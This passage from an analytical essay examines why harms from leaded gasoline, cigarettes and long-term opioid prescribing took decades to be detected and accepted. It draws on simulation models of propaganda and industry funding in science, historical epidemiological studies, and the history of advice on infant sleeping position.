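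Part of the propagandist's power comes from repetition. In the example, a policy maker may hear the same misleading result from both the scientist who produced it and the propagandist, and count it twice. If policy makers recognised these duplicates, they would need to hear from only nine rather than 16 of the 20 scientists for the evidence to favour the truth on average. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting from their simulations, the propagandist had less influence, but the general pattern remained.

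The much-cited letter by Porter and Jick is a real example of this kind of repetition. A doctor who read its claim in ten articles could easily think that ten studies supported it.

Weatherall and colleagues also tested whether a journalist who did not wish to mislead could have a similar effect. In each round, the journalist reported one result favouring B and one favouring A, and policy makers had no other source of information. They still moved towards the truth, because the results favouring B were stronger on average, but much more slowly than if the journalist had reported everything. For many settings of the model, they also did worse than if the journalist had picked two results at random. From 1949 to 1987, federal policy required American broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way. Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used this policy to get its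 side on the air.

### Money inside the scientific community

In all these simulations, the propagandist does not influence the scientists. But the main question is why experts stayed reassured, and Justin Bruner had already worked on that with another philosopher, Bennett Holman.

In *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, Holman and Bruner (2015) added a permanently biased researcher to a community of honest ones. This researcher's data came from a source slanted towards the wrong answer, and no evidence would change the researcher's position. They concluded that such a researcher can prevent the community from ever converging on the truth, and explored remedies, including letting scientists choose whom to trust.

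Choosing which researchers to trust is harder when the evidence is weak. Suppose that a biased researcher's methods make a true success rate of 0.55 look like 0.45. Half of the researcher's ten-trial studies will show fewer than five successes, but so will a quarter of everyone else's, and colleagues could blame the difference on bad luck. In studies of 1,000 trials, the biased researcher would find fewer than 500 successes nearly every time, and honest researchers almost never would. Holman and Bruner likewise found that larger studies make a biased researcher easier to detect and ignore.

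A company may not need anyone to be biased in its favour. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how drugs for irregular heartbeats became widely used in the United States. An irregular heartbeat often preceded a heart attack, so many cardiologists expected suppressing it to save lives. In 1979 Bernard Lown of Harvard warned that the drugs could be dangerous and that most patients did not need them. Lown's colleagues limited treatment to high-risk patients and measured whether the drugs prevented deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who were more enthusiastic about the drugs, measured whether they made the heartbeat more regular, which took days or weeks.

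Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick measure. The companies also organised a conference on how the FDA should evaluate the drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. After Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. The quick measure gradually became standard, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

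Morganroth had held the same views before working with the companies, and many industry-funded researchers helped to run the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies did not have to corrupt anyone. They describe a process of industrial selection, in which money went to researchers whose honest choice of method suited the companies, and those researchers then published more, wrote the textbooks and sat on the FDA's advisory panels.

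To check that industry money could work without changing any scientist's mind, they simulated 20 scientists comparing a drug with no treatment. The drug has a true success rate of 0.45, slightly worse than the 0.5 for no treatment. Each scientist uses a somewhat different method, which can make either option look better or worse than it is. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and a newcomer adopts the method of one of the others, most likely a more productive one. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look good enough, and nobody changes methods to get the money.

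The funding made the community less likely to settle on the truth, and more funding made it less likely still. The funded scientists produced more data and trained more newcomers. For example, a scientist who can run 75 trials a round and receives money for 100 more becomes more than twice as likely to pass on their method. But the money had this effect only when the scientists' methods differed, because if they all used the same accurate method, the company had nobody to select.

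Independent funding made the problem worse when it simply went to the most productive scientists. For example, if a public agency supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials, a scientist who can run only 60 would qualify once the company paid for another 20. The community did much better when the agency ignored company-funded trials in deciding whom to support.

Here the evidence is weak because researchers disagree about how to measure a benefit or a harm, which larger studies cannot resolve. Opioid research had a similar weakness. A 12-week trial was an accepted way to test for pain relief, and companies had good reason to prefer it to a multi-year study of addiction. Clarence Cook Little and David Haddox also resemble Morganroth, since both held views that suited the companies before they went to work for the industry.

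Companies can also choose which questions to fund, rather than which methods. Weatherall and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's support for Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, whose research convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. The finding was true and important, but it also gave the industry another cause of lung cancer to point to. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) calls this kind of funding "industrial distraction" and applies the idea to technology companies. For example, sound research on how users contribute to the harm from a technology can still draw attention away from the technology itself.

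### Later tests

In all the models by Bruner and his colleagues, scientists repeatedly test two options. Schöppl (2025), in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, considers this too simple a picture of science and uses a different model. In it, thirty scientists in a network investigate whether a hypothesis is true by gathering and exchanging nine pieces of evidence. They know how the pieces relate to one another and to the hypothesis, and they interpret each piece correctly. The supply of evidence is limited, so nobody can keep producing misleading results forever.

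Schöppl then made a quarter of the scientists serve an industry. In one version, these scientists investigated and discussed the least informative questions first, which slowed everyone down because irrelevant facts took time away from sharing useful ones. In another version, the industry scientists shared only true facts that pointed the wrong way. Between rounds 10 and 50, the community's average error was roughly twice that of a community without industry influence. The relative gap then widened as the community without industry influence converged on the best available answer. The average includes the industry scientists' own beliefs, and in about 20 percent of runs there were no misleading facts to share.

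These results matter because Schöppl gave the scientists several advantages that real ones lack, and because the misleading facts now affected scientists as well as the public. *Influence and seepage*, an earlier model of climate change denial, also examined how opinions that contradict the evidence can affect scientists.

*Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (2026) supports the point about repetition, though it concerns social networks rather than science. When people in the simulation kept returning to familiar topics, a deceptive source at the centre of the network spread its propaganda effectively through repeated exposure, and opinions became volatile and polarised.

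None of these simulations can show that the same thing happened with lead, cigarettes or opioids. Weatherall and colleagues say their model describes a process that could realistically occur, and they rely on Oreskes and Conway's history for evidence that it did. Agreement among the simulations is also weaker support than agreement among experiments, because modellers choose the rules and several models share their main assumptions.

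### How well the models fit the three products

The propaganda model fits diffuse harm much better than latent harm. It includes chance variation in results but no delay between exposure and harm, so a study done in the first round is as informative as one done in the last. In the model, a study of a million people would give the propagandist nothing misleading to quote. Yet the study of a million Americans that began in 1959 found no marked increase in risk among women who smoked, because few of them had smoked heavily since their youth. A tobacco company could have quoted this result truthfully, and enrolling more women of the same generation would not have changed it. Even scientists who share all their data can therefore agree on the wrong answer while a harm is still developing.

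The model also fits cigarettes less well than we might expect, given that Weatherall and colleagues designed it with cigarettes in mind. In Doll and Hill's study of doctors, heavy smokers died of lung cancer at more than 20 times the rate of non-smokers. With an effect that large, a study of reasonable size would rarely make heavy smoking look safe by chance. The companies relied more on statements by sceptical scientists and research into other causes, so industrial selection and distraction describe their campaign better than the sharing of unlucky results.

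The delay also cannot simply be the product of the two causes, because then there would be no delay without industry money. Yet British doctors paid little attention to Ernest Kennaway's evidence against smoking in 1947, years before the American companies began their campaign. In the propaganda model, too, policy makers lag slightly behind the scientists even when there is no propagandist. More plausibly, weak evidence causes some delay by itself and money lengthens it, most of all where the evidence is weakest.

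Lead is the hardest case for the propaganda model, which assumes a community of independent scientists who reach the truth while others are misled. For decades there was no such community, because Robert Kehoe's industry-funded laboratory did most of the research. The model's best remedy, listening to more scientists, would not have helped much. A health official in 1950 could have read nearly everything published about lead in the general population and been reassured.

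## When each harm could have been detected, and when it was accepted

Each history divides into undetectable years (from launch until the harm could have been detected), undetected years (from then until it was detected) and disputed years (from then until it was accepted). The explanations for the delay differ in which of these periods should be long. If the harm was too slow and too small to notice, the undetectable years should be the longest. If nobody had the job of looking, the undetected years should be the longest. If industry money sustained the reassurance, the disputed years should be long, because a company has little to dispute until somebody finds evidence of harm.

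However, money can also prolong the years in which a harm could be detected but isn't. Lead industry officials threatened Randolph Byers with a lawsuit decades before anyone had shown harm below Kehoe's threshold. A long delay in detection therefore counts against the honest-mistake view, but it doesn't show whether neglect or money was responsible. If weak evidence makes money effective, disputes should last longest where the effect is smallest.

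### Lead

Bellinger and Bellinger explain that in the early 1940s doctors thought a child with lead poisoning would recover completely unless the lead had caused encephalopathy, a severe brain illness that can bring on convulsions and coma. In 1943 Byers and the psychologist Elizabeth Lord reported on 20 children whom a Boston hospital had treated for lead poisoning and sent home. They tested the children's intelligence and asked how they were doing at school. Nineteen of the 20 were doing badly at school, although most of them had test scores in the normal range.

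The study needed only hospital records, standard tests and a psychologist's time. But it had no comparison group, and it did not show whether ordinary exposure did damage.

At about the same time, a team could have studied children without diagnosed poisoning, comparing those with blood lead of about 60 µg/dl, which Kehoe's theory classed as harmless, with those at about 30. Baltimore's health department had offered free blood lead tests since 1935, and many schools already used intelligence tests. The main weakness would have been the blood tests. They required a large sample, which is hard to take from a small child, and stray lead from dust or glassware could spoil the result. Reliable tests on small samples came into wide use only around 1970.

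Either 1943 or 1970 can therefore be defended as the date when the harm became detectable. The date is 1943 if rough measurements were good enough to separate high lead levels from moderate ones, and 1970 if the study needed accurate measurements of many healthy children. For harm at 10 µg/dl, even 1970 is too early. Bellinger and Bellinger point out that researchers needed children with low lead levels as controls, and that restrictions on lead helped to provide them, so each reduction in exposure made the next discovery possible.

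Clair Patterson's 1965 paper challenged Kehoe's claim that ordinary amounts of lead were natural. Patterson calculated how much lead people would absorb from uncontaminated soil, water and food, and estimated that an adult body would naturally contain about 2 milligrams, compared with about 200 in a typical American. The estimate depended on mass spectrometers, which separate atoms by mass, and on laboratories clean enough to keep modern lead out of the samples. Patterson had learned these methods while using lead to date the Earth in the 1950s, and nobody could have made the argument rigorously much before then. Patterson had strong evidence that nearly everyone was contaminated, but much less evidence of what the contamination did to them.

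Evidence of lower test scores in lead-exposed children without symptoms came in the 1970s. In 1975 Philip Landrigan and colleagues reported on children who lived near a smelter in El Paso, Texas. On the non-verbal part of an IQ test, 46 children with blood lead between 40 and 68 µg/dl averaged 95, while 78 similar children with less than 40 averaged 103. The two groups' overall IQ scores did not differ significantly. Another team, funded by the lead and zinc industry's research organisation, also studied children in El Paso and reported no such harm.

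Herbert Needleman's 1979 study was more convincing because it measured exposure better and controlled for confounding more carefully. Needleman's team measured lead in the milk teeth that first- and second-grade children in two towns near Boston were losing, rather than relying on blood tests. Lead builds up in teeth over years. The team compared 58 children with high tooth lead levels with 100 who had low levels, none of whom had ever been diagnosed with lead poisoning. The high-lead children scored about 4.5 points lower on the IQ test, and none of 39 other variables, including the parents' education, could explain the difference. Teachers had also rated the classroom behaviour of all 2,146 children whose teeth the team analysed. The more lead a group of children had in their teeth, the more often teachers described children in that group as distractible or disorganised.

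Needleman was also somewhat lucky. If scores vary as they do in the general population, a simple comparison of 58 children with 100 will detect a true gap of 4.5 points only about 44 percent of the time. Adjusting for family background improves the odds, but an equally careful team could easily have found no significant difference. The chemistry was modern, but the idea behind it dated from the 1920s, when Joseph Aub's group at Harvard showed that the body stores lead in bone.

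The Environmental Protection Agency gave up the old view in December 1977, before Needleman's paper appeared. If we use that date for acceptance, the dispute over lead lasted two years after the El Paso study.

By a stricter standard, a reasonable date for acceptance is later, in 1991, when the Centers for Disease Control lowered its guideline to 10 µg/dl. In 1983 a panel convened by the EPA concluded that Needleman's results neither supported nor refuted the claim that low levels of lead harmed children, and the agency came to rely on the study only after a reanalysis. Bellinger and Bellinger think that the close match between the studies of children and experiments on animals was critical in persuading people that lead, rather than a confounding factor, was the cause.

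Leaded gasoline was off the American market by 1986, according to Kovarik. That date is a poor measure of when lead's harm could have been detected or when it was accepted, because the catalytic converters in new cars from the mid-1970s required unleaded fuel regardless of what anyone believed about lead's effects on children.

The converters also helped scientists settle whether exhaust added much to the lead in people's blood, a question Kehoe had kept open. Between 1976 and 1980, a national health survey took blood samples from thousands of Americans while lead in gasoline was falling, partly because car makers needed unleaded fuel to protect the converters. Average blood lead fell by about 37 percent, closely following the decline in the fuel. This was some of the best evidence about the public's exposure, and Bellinger and Bellinger write that experts had not fully appreciated the importance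 of exhaust until then.

### Cigarettes

Researchers needed little more than hospital patients and a questionnaire to connect smoking with lung cancer. Burney (1959), in *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, mentions a 1928 study by Herbert Lombard and Carl Doering that linked heavy smoking to mouth cancer. It was a case-control study, so the basic method was available by 1928.

Patients were available too. Lung cancer killed 3.8 of every 100,000 white American men in 1930, 10.2 in 1940 and 20.8 in 1950. Even the 1930 rate implies roughly 2,000 deaths a year. The measured effect of smoking would have been weaker then than it later became. But even if smoking only tripled the odds of lung cancer, and a fifth of men without the disease had never smoked, a study of 120 patients and 120 controls would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. The link may therefore have been detectable as early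 as 1930, and it cannot have become detectable much later than 1939, when a German doctor found it.

That doctor, Franz Hermann Müller of Cologne, compared 86 men who had died of lung cancer with 86 healthy men of the same ages. Only 3.5 percent of the dead men had been non-smokers, compared with 16.3 percent of the healthy ones. Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger of Jena published a similar study in 1943, with 93 lung cancer deaths and 270 local men for comparison. Non-smokers made up 3.2 percent of the lung cancer deaths and 15.9 percent of the comparison group. In both studies the odds of lung cancer were between five and six times higher for smokers than for non-smokers, and neither result is likely to be due to chance.

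Both studies had a serious weakness, because the researchers learned about the dead men's smoking from relatives. Schairer and Schöniger sent questionnaires to the families of 195 men and used 93, and they sent 700 to other men and used 270. If heavy smokers' families were especially likely to reply, smoking would look more dangerous than it was. But two further studies, one American (1945) and one Dutch (1948), had much the same results. In the four studies, non-smokers made up 3 to 7 percent of the patients and 16 to 26 percent of the controls. Anyone who had combined the four studies in 1948 would have had a strong case against smoking, but the war had intervened, and Jha notes that English-speaking researchers seldom cited the German work until much later.

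In 1938 the American biologist Raymond Pearl published cruder evidence of the harm, using survival figures for men in Baltimore. Of those alive at 30, about 67 percent of non-smokers lived to 60, compared with 62 percent of moderate smokers and 46 percent of heavy smokers. Doctors who believed that only excess was dangerous could have taken these figures as confirmation.

Five case-control studies appeared in 1950, before statisticians had worked out how to estimate relative risk from such data. Thun, in *When truth is unwelcome*, calculates that with later methods the British study by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill would have reported that smokers had 14 times the risk of people who had never smoked. The largest American study, by Ernest Wynder and Evarts Graham, would have reported nearly 7 times the risk, which Thun considers too high to dismiss as bias.

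The American study was simple to carry out but almost wasn't done. Wynder, a medical student with no training in statistics, became curious after seeing the autopsy of a man who smoked two packs a day. Graham, a famous surgeon and a heavy smoker, doubted the study was worth doing but let Wynder interview patients on the wards. The editors of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* had been hesitating over a smaller study by Morton Levin and colleagues, partly because they were unfamiliar with its design. They published both papers once the larger one arrived with Graham's name on it. Graham gave up smoking in 1951 and died of lung cancer six years later.

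The tobacco companies set up their research committee in the winter of 1953–54, so it cannot explain why so few people looked for harm before 1950 or why the studies of that year persuaded so few. Advertising is one possible explanation. The Surgeon General describes campaigns in the 1930s and 1940s that promised "Not a cough in a carload" and told smokers that Camels helped digestion. The maker of Kool menthol cigarettes offered them to nose and throat specialists to give to patients with colds. R. J. Reynolds advertised that more doctors smoked Camels than any other brand, based on surveys in which its advertising agency often questioned doctors just after giving them free cartons. The American Medical Association ran paid cigarette advertisements in its journal until the end of 1953. It stopped mainly because drug companies had complained that cigarette makers could make medical claims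 without the scrutiny that drugs received.

Advertising probably made smoking seem more normal and less worth investigating. But the advertisements mostly denied irritation and coughing, and hardly anyone was yet asking about cancer. British doctors were also slow to accept the evidence, although the British tobacco industry behaved differently in other respects. Neglect explains the years before 1950 better than a campaign does. Doll and Hill began their study only after the Medical Research Council discussed the rise in lung cancer in 1947, and they expected to find that road tar or car exhaust was to blame.

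Many scientists regarded the 1950 results as suggestive and wanted cohort studies to confirm them. Despite the long delay between smoking and cancer, these studies produced results quickly because the participants had already smoked for decades. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society began enrolling nearly 188,000 men aged 50 to 69 in early 1952 and had clear results by June 1954. They concluded that smoking caused lung cancer and fatal heart disease. Both had been heavy cigarette smokers, and the American Cancer Society's *The Study That Helped Spur the US Stop Smoking Movement* records that they had switched to pipes by the time they presented the findings.

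After 44 months of Hammond and Horn's study, men who smoked only cigarettes had died of lung cancer at a rate of 127 per 100,000 a year, compared with 13 among men who had never smoked. For well-documented cases of the main types of the disease, the rate among men who smoked more than two packs a day was 64 times the rate among men who had never smoked. In Doll and Hill's study of British doctors, the yearly rates per 100,000 were 7 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers. A third study, of 249,000 holders of government life insurance, also found a tenfold difference between regular cigarette smokers and non-smokers. By 1959 Burney could cite these three large studies, which had different participants and very similar results, against critics who mostly offered other interpretations of them.

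Specialists in the causes of cancer had largely accepted by then that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1956 two government institutes and two medical charities set up a study group, which concluded in 1957 that the evidence established "beyond reasonable doubt" that smoking was a cause of the most rapidly increasing type of lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and other leading researchers answered the main objections in detail. They wrote that nobody would have disputed such evidence against a new product that had no addicted users and no large industry behind it.

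The official verdict took longer, partly for political reasons. Four health organisations asked President Kennedy for a commission in June 1961, but the administration was reluctant to act, and Surgeon General Luther Terry decided to begin with a review of the science (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006, *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*). The same paper reports that Terry listed about 150 scientists who had taken no public position on smoking, and let medical bodies, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, strike off any name without giving a reason. The ten who remained included only one epidemiologist and one statistician. They first met in November 1962 and reported in January 1964.

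This procedure took two and a half years, but it gave the verdict unusual authority. The industry could have rejected any of the ten people involved, and all ten accepted that smoking caused lung cancer in men, even though researchers had still not reliably produced lung tumours in animals with tobacco smoke.

The same committee's decisions about other cancers show how much acceptance depended on the size of the effect. Parascandola and colleagues combined the case-control studies available to the committee and compared the results with its conclusions and those of the 1982 Surgeon General's report.

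| Cancer | Odds for smokers compared with non-smokers, 1964 | Judged a result of smoking in 1964? | Odds, 1982 | Judged a result of smoking in 1982? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 5.4 | Yes | – | Yes |
| Larynx | 4.5 | Yes | – | Yes |
| Oesophagus | 2.4 | No | 3.1 | Yes |
| Bladder | 2.3 | No | 2.0 | No |

Scientists now accept that smoking causes all four. In 1964 the product, the industry and the committee were the same for each, so the difference in verdicts must have come mostly from the evidence. The weaker effects were harder to accept partly because researchers had studied them less. This pattern supports the view that weak evidence prolongs a dispute. It doesn't show that money had to be involved, because a cautious committee might be suspicious of a doubling of the odds even if no company had an interest in the answer.

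### What American doctors believed

The historian Robert Proctor wrote in 2012 that as late as 1960 only a third of American doctors believed the case against cigarettes had been established. If so, the profession as a whole did not accept the case until well after the study group's 1957 verdict.

Proctor's figure comes from an American Cancer Society poll in which about a third of doctors agreed that smoking was a major cause of lung cancer. This question was stricter than Proctor's summary implies, because a doctor who thought smoking was one cause among several, or who blamed air pollution more, could have accepted a causal link and still disagreed with the statement. So the figure is good evidence that most doctors did not share the Surgeon General's view that smoking was the principal cause, but weaker evidence that most thought smoking harmless or the question open.

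The same poll found that 43 percent of doctors smoked cigarettes regularly. *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* (Smith, 2008) collected 57 studies and found a rate of about 40 percent for the 1960s, which suggests that the poll reached a fairly typical group.

Doctors' own smoking had begun to fall well before 1960. In one study that followed the same 45 doctors for about twenty years, 64 percent smoked at the start, 46 percent in 1953, 43 percent in 1957 and 30 percent at the end in 1967. The group is tiny, and people give up smoking for many reasons, but doctors may have started to take the risk seriously before they were willing to call it proven. A doctor may want firmer grounds for telling patients that cigarettes cause cancer than for quitting as a precaution, since quitting loses him little. According to *The historical decline of tobacco smoking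 among Australian physicians*, nearly all Australian doctors accepted the dangers of smoking by 1964, but only 39 percent were advising patients not to smoke.

Ignorance of the studies does not explain doctors' hesitation, since they can hardly have known less than the public. In Gallup polls that Duch, Tedin and Williams reprint, 82 percent of Americans had heard by January 1954 that smoking might cause lung cancer, and 90 percent had by June.

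The public positions of medical organisations are an unreliable guide to what their members thought. The Royal College of Physicians in London refused to make a statement on smoking in 1956, but *Medicine and the Public* quotes its president explaining that every doctor must already know of Doll and Hill's work and that advising the public was not the college's job. A new president reversed the policy, and the college published its report in 1962. That year the American Medical Association said it would appoint a committee on smoking, after some members asked for action. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *AMA Takes No Stand Against Smoking* cites a newspaper report that the association gave up because it could not find enough qualified people to serve. As late as September 1963, the Nebraska medical society's journal ran an editorial dismissing the link between smoking and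 lung cancer.

Specialists therefore accepted the harm in about 1957, and American doctors generally had accepted it by 1964. The industry's publicity campaign overlapped with the seven years in between.

### Opioids

Doctors had described morphine addiction in their patients since the 1870s, so they already knew in the 1990s that opioids were addictive. They did not yet know how often addiction and overdose occurred when the drugs were prescribed for years to people with ordinary chronic pain.

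Before OxyContin went on sale in 1996, researchers could have studied how often chronic pain patients had problems controlling their opioid use. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and Kathleen Foley described 38 patients who took opioids for chronic pain, some of them for several years. Only two had problems controlling their use, and both had a history of drug abuse. Supporters of long-term treatment often cited the paper, but with so few patients, the true rate of such problems could have been anywhere from below 1 percent to about 18 percent. A survey of several hundred similar patients at multiple clinics would have narrowed this range considerably.

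Overdoses would have taken longer to study because they are less frequent, and researchers would have had to follow patients for years or search a large health insurer's records. A reasonable late estimate is that they could have detected the harm by 2001, five years after OxyContin's launch. By then millions of Americans had received the drug.

Reports of abuse came quickly. In early 2000 the federal prosecutor for Maine wrote to doctors across the state to warn them about OxyContin abuse. In July 2001 the FDA strengthened the drug's warnings and removed the statement that slow absorption was believed to reduce the risk of abuse. But many of the early reports concerned people who crushed the tablets to get the whole dose at once, and some of them had never had a prescription. Purdue could argue that these people were drug abusers and that their deaths were not evidence about patients who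 took the medicine as directed. This point about the evidence was reasonable, though it also served the company's interests well.

Better evidence came from people who were checking death records for other purposes. In 2005 Gary Franklin and colleagues, who worked with Washington State's insurance scheme for injured workers, reported that 32 of its patients had definitely or probably died from accidental overdoses of prescribed opioids. A year later Leonard Paulozzi and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control reported that the number of death certificates mentioning opioid painkillers had risen by 91 percent between 1999 and 2002.

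Neither study could show how risky treatment was for a typical patient. Kate Dunn and colleagues came much closer in 2010, when they followed 9,940 patients of a Seattle health plan who had begun to take opioids repeatedly for chronic pain. Fifty-one of them overdosed, six fatally. About 1.8 percent of patients on the highest doses overdosed each year, nearly nine times the rate among those on the lowest doses. Some of that difference may have arisen because doctors gave larger doses to people with worse pain, depression or a history of addiction. But the finding was hard to reconcile with the 1997 statement that most opioids appeared to have no fixed upper limit on the dose.

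Experts turned against routine long-term opioid use for chronic pain before anyone had done a good trial of whether it worked. The 2016 guideline from the Centers for Disease Control advised doctors to avoid doses above the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine a day, or to justify them carefully. It also reported that no study had compared long-term opioids with no opioids for chronic pain and measured pain and daily functioning at least a year later. In 2018 Erin Krebs and colleagues published the first randomised trial to follow such patients for a year. Among 240 people with back pain or arthritis, those on opioids functioned no better than those on other painkillers and had slightly more pain.

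### Counting the years

The table below gives an early and a late estimate for each date. It dates the launch of cigarettes to about 1920, when Americans were taking them up in large numbers. Using 1880 instead, when James Bonsack patented the first successful cigarette machine, would add 40 years in which the harm could not have been detected.

| | Leaded gasoline | Cigarettes | Long-term opioids |
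|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1923 | About 1920 | 1996 |
| Detectable date | 1943 or 1970 | 1930 or 1939 | 1996 or 2001 |
| Detection date | 1975 or 1979 | 1950 or 1954 | 2005 or 2010 |
| Acceptance date | 1977 or 1991 | 1957 or 1964 | 2009 or 2016 |

The next table combines these estimates in three ways and gives the number of undetectable, undetected and disputed years for each. Where acceptance came before the detection date, the undetected years end at acceptance and there are no disputed years.

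| Choice of dates | Leaded gasoline | Cigarettes | Long-term opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late detectable date, early detection, early acceptance | 47, 5, 2 | 19, 11, 7 | 5, 4, 4 |
| Early detectable date, late detection, early acceptance | 20, 34, 0 | 10, 24, 3 | 0, 13, 0 |
| Early detectable date, early detection, late acceptance | 20, 32, 16 | 10, 20, 14 | 0, 9, 11 |

The dates in the top row are the most favourable to the honest-mistake view, which does well on them for lead and cigarettes. For lead, the answer depends almost entirely on whether a team in the 1940s could have measured children's blood well enough. The earlier date seems more accurate, because the reassuring threshold was so high that even rough measurements could have cast doubt on it. A sceptic might prefer the mid-1950s, which would divide the years before the El Paso study into about 32 when the harm was undetectable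 and 20 when it was detectable but undetected.

The figures for cigarettes would change most if we counted Müller's study as detection. The dispute would then have lasted from 1939 to 1964, making it the longest of the three intervals. But nearly 15 of those 25 years passed before the tobacco companies formed their research committee, and for much of that time few doctors outside Germany had heard of the evidence. A long dispute is therefore not always a sign of industry money.

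The harm from opioids was undetectable for at most five years, whichever dates we choose. Which study we count as the discovery determines whether the harm then went undetected or disputed for longer. If we count the study of 32 deaths in Washington State, the experts took up to 11 years to respond. If we count Dunn's comparison of doses, most of the delay occurred because no one had looked for the harm.

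In all of these combinations, the dispute over lead lasts at most 16 years out of a total of 54 to 68. If industry money delayed the discovery that low levels of lead harm children, it must have done so mostly before 1975, when there was no convincing study to attack and hardly anyone outside the industry was paying for research.

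## Cases where slow harm and industry money come apart

Lead, cigarettes and opioids all did harm that was hard to see, and all had an industry with good reason to play it down. Their dates alone therefore can't show how long the reassurance would have lasted with only one of these causes. Other cases separate the two causes better. Doctors once gave dangerous advice that hardly anyone profited from, and some very profitable products did obvious harm. Leaded gasoline did both quick and slow harm while the same companies were selling it.

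### The same fuel, with victims anyone could see

Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five of the 49 men who processed tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in Elizabeth, New Jersey, died of lead poisoning. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, report that another 35 had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Newspapers called the additive "looney gas". New York City, Philadelphia and many other places soon banned leaded gasoline, and New York kept its ban for more than three years.

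Accounts of these deaths give different totals because they cover different plants. Five men died at Bayway. The Workers' Health Bureau also learned of at least two deaths at General Motors' site in Dayton, Ohio, and four at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, all since September 1923. That makes 11, the number Grace Burnham gave at the Surgeon General's conference in May 1925. Yandell Henderson told the same conference that counts ranged from 11 to 15, and according to the U.S. Public Health Service's record, he thought some poisonings had gone unreported.

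He was probably right. The *New York Times* later found more than 300 cases of lead poisoning at Deepwater over two years. Workers called the plant "the House of the Butterflies" because so many of them had hallucinated insects. A local editor said that DuPont suppressed news about the plant, and the company had considerable control over the hospital that treated its workers. So a company could keep even fatal poisonings quiet for a while if the victims died one at a time, but not when five men died in five days near New York.

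Sales stopped on 5 May 1925, after drivers had bought about 300 million gallons. The committee that studied the fuel gave this date only eight months later, whereas Rosner and Markowitz put the suspension at the end of the conference on 20 May. Either way, the companies stopped selling a promising product within seven months of the Bayway deaths, although no federal agency had the power to make them.

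The Ethyl company had already begun to remove the most obvious danger by recalling its concentrated additive from garages, which had been mixing it into gasoline themselves. One man in West Virginia wrote that he had filled thousands of small bottles with the concentrate and had often got it on his arms up to the elbows. Thomas Midgley blamed the deaths in the plants on careless workers and recommended stricter discipline. At a press conference he washed his hands in the additive to show that it was safe, although he had taken a long holiday in Florida a year earlier to recover from lead poisoning.

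Alice Hamilton thought the factories were the easier problem. She told the conference that a company could control conditions inside a plant, but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?" Henderson, the fuel's severest critic, estimated that someone who spent ten hours a day in New York's traffic would inhale about half a milligram of lead a day. He cited another expert's estimate that a full milligram a day would almost certainly cause distinct poisoning. By these estimates, most people on the street would take in less than the dose expected to make them visibly ill.

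The committee treated the danger to workers and the danger to the public as separate questions, writing that the accidents "threw no direct light" on the second. But in practice, making the factories safer replaced investigating the risk to everyone else. The regulations of 1926 dealt mainly with the men who mixed the additive. Robert Kehoe later wrote that the committee had found no evidence of immediate danger to the public, so further studies should continue at the industry's expense rather than the taxpayer's. But the absence of immediate danger to the public, of the kind the Bayway men had suffered, was poor evidence about slow harm.

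The visible poisonings halted sales within months, while the reassurance about slow harm lasted until at least 1977. The companies and their motives were the same, so much of the difference must be due to how hard the slow harm was to see. But the remedies also differed greatly in cost. Ethyl could protect its workers and stay in business, but to protect the public from exhaust fumes it would have had to give up the product.

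### Long delays without much of an industry

For decades, many doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. This made sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the sudden, unexplained death of a baby, much more common. The advice didn't promote a product, so it shows that a dangerous reassurance can last for decades with little industry money behind it.

*Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) compared the advice in 83 books and pamphlets with the results of 40 studies. The texts that recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts appeared from 1943 to 1988. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended the back in the 1955 edition of his childcare book and the front in the 1956 edition. He later explained that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might develop a flattened head,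 but nobody had tested whether the front was safer.

In 1944 a New York pathologist reported that about two-thirds of the babies thought to have suffocated had been lying face down (68 percent, according to the Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position*, 2026). New York State began a short-lived campaign against the position. The next year a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed did not fall unless he used a rubber sheet. He also objected that the suffocation theory made grieving parents feel guilty.

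By 1970 two studies had compared the sleeping positions of babies who died with those of healthy babies. Gilbert and colleagues combined them and found that the odds of sudden infant death syndrome were 2.93 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). They argue that a systematic review, which collects and combines all the studies on a question, would have revealed the danger at least 15 years before experts recognised it. Books stopped recommending the front position in 1988, and Britain began its national "Back to Sleep" campaign in 1991.

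The evidence in 1970 was not overwhelming, however. The confidence interval is wide, and if we compare front sleeping with all other positions rather than only the back, the result did not become statistically significant until 1986. A sceptical paediatrician in 1970 could reasonably have asked for another study, but nobody published one for 16 years, although several teams were collecting the data. One early researcher had doubted his own result because it was significant for the position in which babies usually slept but not for the position in which parents found them. Another found that 85 percent of the SIDS victims in a large American study had been face down, and dismissed this as normal for the community without giving any figures for healthy babies.

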